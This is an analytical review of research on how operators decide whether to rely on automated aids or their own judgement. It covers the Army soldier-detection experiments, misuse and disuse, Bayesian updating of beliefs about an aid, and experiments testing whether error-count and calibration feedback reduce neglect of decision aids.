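# Performance feedback and the decision to rely on automation: whether it reduces misjudgements, and which combinations work best

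## How operators choose between their own judgement and a machine's

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Much of it assists a person who makes the final decision. For example, a pilot may accept a flight computer's proposed route or plan another, and a soldier may rely on a device that distinguishes friend from enemy or on their own eyesight. Researchers call the machine an automated aid, the person the operator, and the operator's choice between the aid's judgement and their own an automation usage decision. To choose well, operators have to know which of the two is more likely to be right, and many do not. The obvious remedy is what psychologists call performance feedback, which tells operators how many judgements they, the aid or other people have got right and wrong.

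Much of the experimental evidence on this remedy comes from studies that the US Army funded between 1999 and 2009. Psychologists at Cameron University in Oklahoma, Appalachian State University in North Carolina and the Army Research Laboratory ran them, mostly with students as participants. The question mattered to the Army because it was giving soldiers more and more automated aids on the assumption that a person and a machine together would outperform either alone. However, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) observed in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* that the spread of automation had not brought comparable gains in performance.

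A more accurate machine does not necessarily improve the combined performance of machine and operator, because that depends on what the operator does with the machine's answer. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods of a person monitoring a system with the help of an alarm. The alarm setting that gave the machine its own best score, with the most detections and the fewest false alarms, did not give the best score for the machine and person together.

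### Misuse and disuse

The terms misuse, disuse and abuse come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance. It can lead to both misuse and disuse, but it is not a choice the operator makes.

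Dzindolet and colleagues cite a plane crash as an example of a human-machine team going wrong. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending through a valley towards Cali in Colombia. They typed part of the code for a navigational beacon near Cali into the flight management system. The database held a very similar code for a beacon at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them, and the computer listed that one first. The crew chose the first item out of habit. The aircraft turned towards Bogotá and soon afterwards hit a mountain.

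Disuse of automation often begins with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault is present in one check out of a thousand, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of checks where there is no fault, then over a thousand checks it will go off about once for a real fault and about ten times for nothing. Operators learn to ignore such an alarm because it is usually wrong.

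Terms like "overreliance" and "underuse" do not settle whether operators are wrong to ignore an aid, because they do not specify how much reliance would be right. Dzindolet and colleagues supply a standard from rational choice, under which a decision maker relies on the aid only when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. By this standard, disuse means not relying on an aid when relying on it would give better results, and misuse means relying on it when one's own judgement would give better results. This report uses the terms in these senses from here on. The Army group's definition of disuse changed between its 2001 and 2003 reports, and in 2001 the group also used a separate formula to score disuse, which is discussed below.

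"Better results" has to mean better on average. If an operator overrules the more accurate aid and happens to be right, the decision still counts as disuse, unless something about that case gave the operator good reason to think the aid was wrong.

### Three steps and three errors

In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce divide the decision to rely on automation into steps and link each step to an error.

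An operator who does not realise that both an automated and a manual option are available makes a recognition error. The Cali crew may have made something close to this error when they reflexively took the top item on the list. Automation bias, the psychologists Mosier and Skitka's term for using a machine's output as a shortcut in place of one's own search and checking, may also be close to a recognition error. If the answer is already on the screen, the operator may never consider doing without it.

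The operator next estimates how well each option is likely to do. If an error in one or both estimates leads the operator to misjudge which option is more likely to succeed, the operator has made an appraisal error. Most research on misuse and disuse concerns appraisal errors.

The operator then has to act on the comparison. Some people know which option is better but choose the other. Beck and his co-authors called this an action error in 2002. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task* (2009), Beck, McKinney and colleagues called it an intent error, the term used below.

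People sometimes knowingly choose the worse option, even with money at stake, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In one of the early Army experiments, participants explained in writing why they had staked their reward on their own answers, and many described a kind of duty to do so. One student felt that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do". Showing people error counts does not address this reason. It is also not specific to machines. Dzindolet and colleagues found it in 24 (44%) of the participants whose alternative was another person's answers, and in only 9 (17%) of those whose alternative was a machine's.

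Beck and colleagues tested this more directly by telling operators how many errors a machine and a human had each made on a detection task. For some operators the human was themselves, and for others it was another person. Operators choosing between themselves and the machine showed more disuse and less misuse than those choosing between another person and the machine, a difference that should not have appeared if only accuracy mattered. The researchers attributed it to a wish to compete with the machine, which they named the John Henry effect after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. Because disuse was higher while misuse was lower, the result suggests a general preference for relying on oneself and not merely carelessness, which should have made both errors more common.

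Experimenters infer intent errors rather than observe them. A participant who has seen the performance figures and still prefers their own answers may be ignoring the figures, doubting them, or expecting to do better next time. Only the first is an intent error. Using a machine that makes no mistakes can reduce this uncertainty. Cornelius (2015) used one for simulated combat firing decisions in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, a thesis that Beck supervised. Participants with access to the machine's advice made fewer errors overall. But when they did choose wrongly, they took longer than people who had no machine, which would fit with their having considered the advice before going against it.

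Because the decision has several steps, feedback can do only so much. Figures on past performance can inform the operator's estimates, but they don't help an operator who doesn't see that there is a choice, or sway one who has decided on other grounds. This is why the Army group later added training in how to act on the figures.

### Perceived utility

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that operators compare their estimate of an aid's reliability with their view of their own ability. Several theories of trust in machines consider only the estimate of reliability, which Dzindolet and colleagues argue is meaningless to a decision maker without a standard to compare it with. They call the result of the comparison the perceived utility of the aid, which is high if the operator thinks the aid is better than they are and low if the operator thinks it is worse.

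They drew the idea partly from experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation, and one subsystem broke down from time to time. Participants' choice of mode was related to how they rated the automation's ability relative to their own. They rarely switched modes during a session, even after a breakdown, so people may make the comparison early and seldom revisit it.

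Because perceived utility depends on two estimates, an error in either can reverse the choice. Suppose an operator makes 40 errors in 200 judgements and the aid makes 20. The operator, who does not know this, might believe any of the following:

| Believed own errors | Believed aid errors | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | Aid | Correct; both estimates are right |
| 15 | 20 | Self | Disuse; the operator overrates themselves |
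| 40 | 50 | Self | Disuse; the operator underrates the aid |
| 25 | 5 | Aid | Correct, though both estimates are off by 15 |

The last row shows that an operator can badly misjudge both error counts and still choose well, as long as they rank the two correctly. Correcting only one estimate therefore does not guarantee a good choice. An operator who learns that the aid made 20 errors, but still believes they made 15 themselves, will continue to rely on their own judgement. Misuse occurs when the aid is less accurate than the operator but the operator believes it is more accurate.

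Operators probably misjudge both their own ability and the machine's. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a large social psychology literature on self-serving bias, which shows that people exaggerate their part in group work, take too much credit for success and overestimate how much they can finish in a given time. Operators are therefore likely to overrate their own detection skills. People also overrate machines, at least before working with one. Participants who were about to make 200 judgements, and who knew that their aid was imperfect, expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors and a human helper about 46. These biases push the operator's choice in opposite directions, and which is stronger may depend on how much experience the operator has with the machine.

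The comparison may also explain why people rely more on a more reliable machine in some experiments but not in others. In a flight simulation that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993, participants did two tasks by hand while automation monitored a third. They over-relied on the automation whether it was right 87.5% or 56.25% of the time, so long as the rate stayed constant. When the rate alternated between the two levels every ten minutes, their reliance became more appropriate. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, improving an aid changes behaviour only if it leads operators to judge the aid better than themselves. That is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, and it can fit almost any result unless experimenters ask participants to rate both the machine and themselves. The group later tested the effects of perceived utility directly. *The Perceived Utility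 of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments, with nearly 275 students, that compared reliance on machines with reliance on people.

### The soldier-detection task

The Army-funded experiments use variations of one task. A participant views about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, on a computer. About half of the slides contain one soldier in some degree of camouflage, sometimes easy to spot and sometimes hard. The rest show only terrain. Each slide stays on the screen for about three quarters of a second. The participant then takes as long as they like to say whether a soldier was there, and rates their confidence on a five-point scale. Participants are told that reporting an absent soldier and missing a present one are equally serious mistakes.

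The aid is a "contrast detector". Participants learn that a computer routine scans each photograph for contrasts that suggest a human being. If the scan indicates that a soldier is probably present, the word "present" appears with a red circle; otherwise, "absent" appears with a green one.

The experiments come in two versions, which differ in when the aid's answer appears.

In the aid-first version, participants see the detector's answer before giving their own. *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2001) used this arrangement with 91 students and 226 slides. Some students worked without a detector. The others had one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, and they knew the figure. On each slide, participants decide how much to rely on the detector, and can adopt its answer, ignore it or give it some weight.

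In the aid-after version, the participant answers and rates their confidence before seeing the detector's answer on each trial. At the end, the experimenter offers 50 cents in student cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly picked trials. The participant makes a single choice of whether their own answers or the detector's will count on those ten, then explains it in writing. Before choosing, some participants learn how many errors they and the detector made.

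The aid-after version isolates the appraisal step quite well. The experimenter states both options, so participants cannot overlook one. The detector's answer comes too late to serve as a shortcut. A wish to avoid effort cannot explain the choice either, because participants have already done all the work and both options are equally easy. Participants who still pick the worse option have either misjudged the two records or disregarded them, and accurate feedback ought to remove the misjudgement. However, the procedure differs somewhat from ordinary work, where few operators hand over a whole batch of decisions after making them all.

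### How each version measures misuse and disuse

In the aid-after version, choosing oneself counts as disuse if the detector made fewer errors than the participant, and choosing the detector counts as misuse if it made more. Among participants whose detector made fewer errors than they did, the disuse rate is the share who chose themselves. This scoring follows the rational-choice definition directly, but it yields only one decision per person.

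In the aid-first version nobody announces a choice, and the experimenters have to infer reliance from the pattern of mistakes. They split the slides into those on which the detector was wrong and those on which it was right, and work out an error rate for each set:

- misuse = p(error | aid wrong), the probability that the participant errs when the aid has erred;
- disuse = p(error | aid right), the probability that the participant errs when the aid is correct.

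The error rates come from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for analysing judgements about whether something is present. The analyst uses the answers and confidence ratings to plot the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms, from the strictest criterion to the loosest. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect observer and 0.5 for one who guesses. The error rate is 1 minus the area.

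These scores do not measure quite what their names suggest, as a simplified model makes plain. Let *e* be the probability that a participant errs when judging alone, and suppose that on a fraction *r* of slides the participant just copies the aid. If the participant's own mistakes fall independently of the aid's, then

p(error | aid wrong) = *r* + (1 − *r*)*e*

p(error | aid right) = (1 − *r*)*e*

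The misuse score exceeds the disuse score by *r*. A participant who ignores the aid completely and errs on 20% of slides scores 0.20 for both misuse and disuse. One who copies the aid every time scores 1 for misuse and 0 for disuse. Yet if the aid errs on only 10% of slides, copying it every time halves the participant's errors, and is not misuse by the rational-choice definition. On this model, any influence of the aid, sensible or not, raises the misuse score above the disuse score.

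Dzindolet and colleagues' best-known contrast is between their aid-first and aid-after experiments. In the aid-first experiment, the misuse score was higher than the disuse score, 0.27 against 0.13. In the aid-after experiments, most participants chose their own answers even after learning that the detector was far better. The group takes this reversal as indirect evidence for automation bias, which can operate only when the machine's answer comes first. They may well be right, but the experiments also used different measures, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of the measure.

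Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used a different standard for tasks of this kind. They gave people an aid that was 93% reliable and compared their performance with that of a statistically ideal combination of person and aid. This standard is useful because an ideal combination can outperform both the person and the aid. A participant who is unsure about most slides but saw the soldier clearly on one should trust the aid on the uncertain slides and overrule it on the clear one. Neither conditional error rate can be used to distinguish this good judgement from luck.

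### What a wrong choice costs

In the aid-after version, the operator's choice affects their expected pay. In the earlier example, the operator made 40 errors on 200 slides and the aid made 20. The operator was right on 80% of the slides, so they can expect 8 correct answers on ten random trials, worth $4.00. The aid was right on 90%, so choosing it would earn them $4.50 on average, 50 cents more than relying on their own answers.

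A person whose record equals the aid's loses no money by choosing themselves, so the choice is neither disuse nor a mistake. In one experiment, some students learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, and 71% of them justified choosing themselves by saying that they would earn no more by choosing the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that people in this position prefer themselves because it gives them a feeling of control.

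Fifty cents is a small sum, and larger stakes might change behaviour, though it is less clear in which direction. The framework of Dzindolet and colleagues predicts that high rewards make people work harder at a task and rely less on the aid, which can produce disuse, but they also predict that higher rewards would have reduced disuse in their own experiments. These predictions could both hold if timing matters. During the task, a motivated operator may put in effort instead of relying on the machine. Once the task is over, a larger reward can only increase the incentive to choose whichever has the better record, the operator or the machine.

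An operator learns very little from a single payment. If the operator's mistakes and the aid's are independent, the aid's answers earn more in roughly 60% of ten-trial draws, and the operator's own answers earn more in about one in six. The rest are ties. A participant can therefore earn more by making the wrong choice. The counts over all 200 slides are a much safer guide, if the operator has them and believes them.

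## How a record of errors changes an operator's estimates

Feedback corrects an appraisal error only if it leads the operator to judge correctly whether they or the aid is more accurate. It can do this by changing their estimate of the aid's accuracy, their own, or both. The further apart the estimates are beforehand, the larger the change must be. If the aid is more accurate, an operator who thinks they are right 92% of the time and the aid 90% may need only a small correction, whereas one who sees a gap of 20 points in their own favour can revise their estimates considerably and still make the wrong choice.

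### What an ideal learner would conclude

Operators usually expect something of an aid before they see any record of its performance, and a handful of trials is not enough reason to discard that expectation. Bayes' rule specifies how much weight it should keep. When the evidence consists of right and wrong answers, statisticians call the calculation beta-binomial updating. It treats the expectation as though it were a record of earlier trials. If an operator expects an accuracy of *m*, with a firmness worth *n* trials, and the aid then gives *c* correct and *w* wrong answers, the new estimate is

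(*nm* + *c*) / (*n* + *c* + *w*)

Suppose an operator expects an aid to be right 90% of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if they had already watched ten trials. The aid then gets 14 out of 20 right. The operator's new estimate combines these results with the imaginary nine out of ten, which gives 23 out of 30, or 77%. If the operator knows that their own accuracy is 80%, they should now rely on themselves.

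An operator who revises their estimate only half as far stops at 83%. That is a change of almost 7 points in the right direction, but they still wrongly pick the machine.

Whether more feedback would help people who fall short of the ideal depends on how they fall short. Some might count each trial as half a trial. The 14 right and 6 wrong answers then become 7 and 3. Added to the original expectation, they make 16 out of 20, or 80%, which ties with the operator's own accuracy. If the aid goes on getting 70% right, a slightly longer record will lead these operators to the correct choice. Others might stay anchored to their original expectation and always stop halfway between it and the Bayesian estimate. As the record grows, the Bayesian estimate approaches 70%, so theirs approaches 80% but never falls below it, and more feedback won't change their choice.

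Even an ideal learner can choose wrongly after a short record, particularly if they start with a firm opinion of their own accuracy. Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time but believes the figure is 93%, and gives that belief as much weight as 100 observed trials. The aid is right 90% of the time, as the operator expects, but the operator gives this belief the weight of only ten trials. If both perform exactly at their true accuracy for 20 trials, the operator should estimate their own accuracy at 91% and the aid's at 90%, and will keep relying on themselves. After 200 trials, the estimates should be 84% and 90%, and the operator will switch to the aid.

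### How far people move in practice

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people's actual updating with this benchmark. They recruited 240 US adults to work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, in random order, for 7,200 trials in all.

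On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They were then shown the AI's answer, the correct answer and, if they had given one, their own. After that, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial and how confident they were in their own ability. These were good conditions for learning, because participants got the correct answer sooner than most workplaces could supply it.

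The benchmark depended on how firmly each participant held their initial belief, so before each task the researchers asked what the participant would believe if the AI's next answer were correct and if it were wrong. A wider gap between the two replies meant a less firmly held belief. In the example above, someone whose 90% expectation carried the weight of ten trials would go up to 91% after a correct answer and down to 82% after a wrong one.

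Participants updated in the right direction, but at about half the Bayesian rate. A regression slope of 1 would have matched the Bayesian benchmark; the actual slope was 0.52 for the replies that passed the strictest checks, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules. The benchmark depends on participants' guesses about their own reactions, so if they exaggerated how much a single answer would sway them, they would look more conservative than they were.

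The slope measures how differently participants reacted to right and wrong answers, and that difference was about half what the benchmark required. Before running the regression, the researchers subtracted each participant's average change within a task from every individual change. The average change over ten trials is the total change divided by ten, so this step removes the total movement from the analysis. The slope therefore doesn't show what share of the total distance participants moved, and the operator who stops at 83% is a simplification.

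Psychologists call this sluggishness conservatism, and it is not limited to judgements about machines. *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait* found that, except when their prior beliefs were extreme, people changed their beliefs about their own performance less than Bayes' rule prescribes, after both good and bad news. Operators may therefore be as slow to revise their view of themselves as their view of the aid. *The Bayesian Sampler* describes a related habit, also called conservatism, of avoiding probabilities close to 0 or 1. This may do less harm to decisions about using automation, because moving both estimates towards 50% by the same rule does not change which one is higher.

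### What the average conceals

An average of half the Bayesian rate could mean that everyone moves half as much as they should, or that some reports move fully and others don't move at all. When Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their data in *The Belief Update Gate*, they found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs did not change from one trial to the next. Among the reports that did change, the slope was 0.95, close to the ideal.

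The same average estimate can lead to different decisions about whether to use automation. In the worked example, if every operator's estimate stopped at 83%, all of them would wrongly choose the machine. If half the estimates stayed at 90% and half moved to 77%, the average would still be about 83%, but half the operators would choose correctly.

The figure of 0.95 is probably too high, because selecting the reports that changed favours occasions when people reacted strongly. Participants may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to enter a new estimate. But the people who never changed their estimates were about 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy at both the start and the end of a task, so they did not stick with their estimates because they were already right. Everyone else's error fell from about 30 points to 21.

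The beta-binomial formula is a standard for how people ought to learn, but few people learn that way. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared it with other models of learning, using data from 240 students who had classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After every decision, the students found out whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, the beta-binomial formula fitted best for at most 9% in any condition, while a model with no learning fitted best for up to 47%.

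The model that did best overall gives extra weight to recent events. It builds on the delta rule, in which the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, counted as 100% if the aid was right and 0% if it was wrong. The model applies this rule at both a slow and a fast rate, and uses the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold.

Suppose both learners start at 90%, the slow one moves 3% of the way toward each outcome and the fast one 40%, and the threshold is 30 points. These values are fairly typical of the fitted ones. After one error by the aid, the slow estimate is 87% and the fast one 54%. The gap exceeds the threshold, so the operator reports 54%. If the aid is right on the next trial, the fast estimate recovers to 72%, the gap falls below the threshold, and the operator reports the slow estimate, now 88%. A single error can therefore cause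 a large but brief change of opinion, even in an operator whose long-run estimate hardly moves.

Weighting recent trials heavily is reasonable if an aid's reliability may change, and in seven of the eight conditions it did, without the students knowing when. But the Bayesian formula did no better in the condition where reliability stayed at 75%, where it fit best for only 4% of students. The response scale may also have influenced how often people revised their estimates. Strickland's students used a slider that returned to 50% before every report, so they had to enter their estimate again each time. A slider that stays at the last answer makes it easier to leave the estimate unchanged.

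### From one task to the next

Participants in the three-task experiment also carried beliefs over from one task to another. In the main analysis by Biswas and colleagues, participants whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief 3 points higher. Part of this may reflect lasting differences between people, some of whom rate AI highly whatever the task. When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, the figure fell to 0.4 points and was indistinguishable from zero. That comparison is a weak test, though, because each person moved between tasks only twice.

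The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. Judging by the regression on the AI's actual earlier accuracy, participants who had just done the task on which it was 90% accurate gave first estimates on the next task about 5 points higher than those who had just done the task on which it was 30% accurate. Some real carry-over occurred, but it was small compared with the 60-point difference in accuracy.

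Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same assistant performed all three tasks, and success at one could be modest evidence of competence at another. But an operator who has seen an excellent record on one kind of work may initially overestimate the aid on a kind it does poorly.

### From estimates to reliance

Biswas and colleagues found that participants were more likely to let the AI answer if they thought it was more accurate, and less likely if they were more confident in themselves. In the model that includes both factors, the odds of delegating were about 21% higher for each 10-point increase in belief in the AI and about 14% lower for each 10-point increase in self-confidence. The abstract reports this correctly, but in the introduction they write that self-confidence did not predict delegation once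 they had controlled for beliefs about the AI.

This fits the idea of perceived utility, which is that operators compare the aid with themselves. If both ratings rise by 10 points, the two effects nearly cancel out. Feedback that improves an operator's opinion of the aid may therefore have little effect on reliance if it also makes them more confident in themselves. However, the evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not assign beliefs or confidence at random.

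### How many trials separate two error rates

Operators also need a long enough record, because an error count over a limited number of trials gives only a rough estimate of the underlying error rate. The standard error measures the typical size of a chance deviation in that estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for comparing the test scores of two AI models, and they apply equally well to an operator and an aid. For an error rate *p* over *n* trials, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the two sets of errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two error rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

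For error rates of 20% and 10%, the standard error of the observed difference is 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. After 200 trials it is about 3.5 percentage points, so the true difference of 10 points is 2.8 standard errors. After 20 trials it is about 11 points, and the same difference is 0.9 standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats a difference of one standard error as very weak evidence, since chance alone produces one at least that large 32% of the time. The usual threshold is 1.96 standard errors, which chance exceeds 5% of the time.

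| Trials | True difference, in standard errors | Chance that the aid's record is no better than the operator's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 25% |
| 50 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 0.3% |

After 20 trials, there is a one in four chance that the record will show the better aid making at least as many errors as the operator, even if the operator reads it perfectly. Miller's sample size formula gives about 196 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in error rates at the usual significance threshold, so the Army group's 200 slides were about enough. If the operator's error rate were 15% instead of 20%, the same test would need about 680 trials.

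These figures change if operator and aid judge the same items, as they do in the soldier-detection task. Some slides may be hard for both, and a run of hard slides then raises both error counts, which distorts the difference less than if only one count rose. Miller explains that the analyst can use this by calculating the difference on each item. Only the items on which exactly one is wrong affect the result. If the aid errs only on slides that the operator also gets wrong, a 10-point difference amounts to 4.7 standard errors after 200 trials and 1.5 after 20. If the two never err on the same slide, the figures are 2.6 and 0.8, slightly lower than for independent errors. An operator who sees only the two totals cannot tell which case applies.

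All of this concerns how well a record predicts future performance, which most operators need to know. But in the aid-after version of the Army task, the ten paid trials come from those already completed, so participants have no underlying error rate to estimate. A participant who believes they made 40 errors and the aid made 20 has no statistical reason to prefer their own answers, whatever they expected of the aid beforehand.

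## Feedback on the machine, on the operator and on other people

An operator who overrates their own eyesight most needs to see their own error count, while one who underrates the detector most needs to see the detector's. Trainers can rarely tell in advance which mistake an operator is making, so it would help to know whether one kind of feedback is generally more useful.

Feedback on the operator and feedback on the aid are fully separate only when they are given as totals. If a task has two possible answers, such as "present" and "absent", and the operator sees the aid's answer on every trial, then an operator who learns that their own answer was wrong can work out whether the aid was right. The aid was wrong if it agreed with them and right if it disagreed. Trial-by-trial feedback on either one therefore provides a full record of both, at least for an operator who does this reasoning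 each time and remembers the results. An operator who is told only that they made 40 errors in 200 trials cannot tell from that total how many the aid made.

### The machine's record or one's own

Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, gave ten people feedback on the automation's performance and another ten feedback on their own performance. All twenty identified targets with the help of automation whose reliability changed by different amounts and for different lengths of time across four scenarios. Those who received feedback on the automation corrected their estimates of its reliability sooner, especially when the change was large and long-lasting. However, the kind of feedback made no difference to trust ratings or performance.

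Sarter and Lu infer that trust and performance are closely linked and matter more for reliance than perceived reliability does. Two groups of ten are too small to support this inference. A standard test on groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological experiment. It would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about four times in five. Even if both groups had the same average trust rating, the data would be compatible with a true difference of up to 0.9 standard deviations in either direction.

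The faster correction of perceived reliability is more credible, because only a large difference is likely to show up in such a small sample. However, differences found in small samples tend to be overestimates. The result is also expected, since one group received information about what it had to estimate. Because every participant received some feedback, the experiment can show which of the two kinds works better, but not whether either is better than none.

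If the result is right, it fits the idea of perceived utility, since a better estimate of the aid alone may not change the operator's choice. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) likewise treats reliance as depending on both trust and self-confidence.

### Overconfidence as a cause of disuse

Psychologists measure overconfidence by asking people how sure they are of each answer. If their confidence averages 75% and they get 62% right, they are overconfident by 13 points. Overconfident people may decline a useful aid because they think they don't need it.

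Disuse outside the laboratory can be extreme. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, cite a formula for diagnosing acute heart disease that was highly accurate in an emergency room while its use was mandatory. When its use was optional, physicians there applied it to only 2.8% of patients. Overconfidence is one possible reason, but physicians may also feel that diagnosis is their duty, or doubt that a formula that is accurate on average is right about the patient in front of them.

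An experiment with baseball fans comes closer to isolating overconfidence. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked participants which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years, and told them that always picking the player whose team finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. As Sieck and Arkes describe the results, people who knew less about baseball relied more on the rule and got more answers right, while those who knew more were more confident. This is still a correlation, and knowledgeable fans may have ignored the rule because they enjoyed working out the answers rather than because they expected to beat it.

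Sieck and Arkes tested whether overconfidence causes disuse by trying to reduce overconfidence with feedback and then checking whether people used an aid more. Participants played new attorneys predicting whether prospective jurors would allow a terminally ill patient to end their own life. The jurors were real respondents to a 1993 American survey. Participants saw each juror's age, political party, drinking habits, attendance at religious services and opinion of premarital sex. They then made a prediction and estimated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right.

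The aid was a statistical equation, and participants could see its answer by clicking a button. It was right on about 77% of the people whose data the researchers used to build it, and on 74% of the new cases. Participants without access to it were right on 61% or 62%. They would have been right on 70% if they had looked only at each juror's opinion of premarital sex.

The first experiment used the simplest kind of feedback. Half of the 114 students were told the correct answer after judging each of 120 jurors, and then everyone judged another 60 without feedback. Those who had received feedback were about as overconfident as those who had not. Among students with access to the equation, those who had received feedback looked at its answer on 30% of trials and the others on 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

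In the second experiment, 148 paid participants received the correct answers as they went along, and about half also received calibration feedback, which compares a person's confidence with their accuracy. Bar graphs showed these participants their average confidence next to their percentage correct, first for all trials, then for those on which they had agreed with the equation, and then for those on which they had disagreed. For each graph, they had to say whether they had been overconfident. The calibration feedback had no detectable effect, although it should have been close to ideal, because the last graph showed participants how often they had been right to go against the equation.

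In their third experiment, Sieck and Arkes made the figures harder to ignore. The 75 students first judged 60 jurors without the equation and without learning the answers. Half of them then saw the graph and had to enter, from memory, their average confidence, percentage correct, and the direction and size of the adjustment they should make. They could look at the graph again but had to get every entry right before going on. Everyone could then use the equation, and those who had done the exercise used it considerably more than those who had not.

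| Feedback | Trials on which people viewed the equation | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer after each juror | 30%, against 43% without | 65%, against 65% | 11 points, against 12 |
| Calibration graph | 26%, against 29% | 67%, against 67% | 6 points, against 7 |
| Calibration graph with questions from memory | 68%, against 48% | 68%, against 64% | 6 points, against 10 |

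The figures for the second experiment leave out people whom the researchers also prompted to monitor themselves, a separate treatment discussed below.

The third experiment is good evidence that feedback on the operator alone can reduce disuse, but weaker evidence about why. Average confidence during the test was 74% in both groups, so overconfidence fell only because the feedback group became more accurate, and it became more accurate because it used the equation. Sieck and Arkes had anticipated this, since people who look at the equation also see its confidence, which averaged 75%, and may adopt it. They ran a separate check with a few dozen people to show that the exercise lowers confidence when there is no equation. Confidence was 71.1% with the exercise and 74.6% without it. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted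 direction.

It is also unclear whether the questions answered from memory made the difference. Participants in the third experiment learned how they had performed before they were introduced to the equation, whereas those in the second had already spent 120 trials mostly ignoring it. The same figures may be less likely to change the behaviour of people who are already used to relying on themselves.

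Even the successful feedback did little to correct participants' overestimates of how often they were right when they disagreed with the equation. After the first experiment, those without feedback estimated that they had been right in 61% of these cases, and those with feedback estimated 49%. Both groups had in fact been right in only about a quarter of them, and the equation in the rest. In the third experiment, people who had done the exercise still overestimated themselves by 34 points, compared with 36 in the control group. Some of these estimates may be guesses, since people who had not looked at the equation could not know when they disagreed with it.

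These disagreements account for almost all the accuracy lost through disuse. In the first experiment, participants with access to the equation disagreed with it on about 20% of trials. If they were right on a quarter of those, always siding with the equation would have raised their overall accuracy from 65% to 75%, which is about the equation's own accuracy.

People may keep overruling an aid in such cases because they judge each case separately. Someone looking at a devout juror who doesn't drink may have a persuasive theory about that juror, and an overall percentage doesn't show that the theory is wrong. One participant, who used the equation to check their intuition, wrote, "If they did differ, however, I still went with my gut feeling."

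Another part of the second experiment increased use of the aid without making people less confident. Every 40 trials, the researchers asked some participants whether they had been right at least half the time when they differed from the equation. In the later test, these participants looked at the equation on 39% to 48% of trials, compared with 26% to 29% for the others. The question encouraged them to look at the equation often during training, without requiring it, so they may simply have become used to it. Sieck and Arkes suggest that raising people's confidence in an aid may be more practical than lowering their confidence in themselves.

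### What other people achieve

Operators who doubt their own figures, or don't have any yet, could learn from how others have done. In a second task, Arkes and colleagues asked participants to judge from three grades whether each of several students had made the honours roll. They gave participants a rule that was 70% accurate, which was to answer yes if at least two of the grades were A's and no otherwise. They warned one group that most people cannot do better than 70%, and that those who try do a lot worse. According to *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), most participants still departed from the rule and scored lower than if they had followed it. They departed from it more when they received feedback during the task.

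The warning clearly did not stop most people from breaking the rule at least sometimes, though they might have broken it more often without one. A statement about "most people" allows for exceptions, and the self-serving bias described earlier would lead many participants to see themselves as exceptions. Some may also have doubted the rule, trusted what they already knew about grades, or taken the warning as a challenge.

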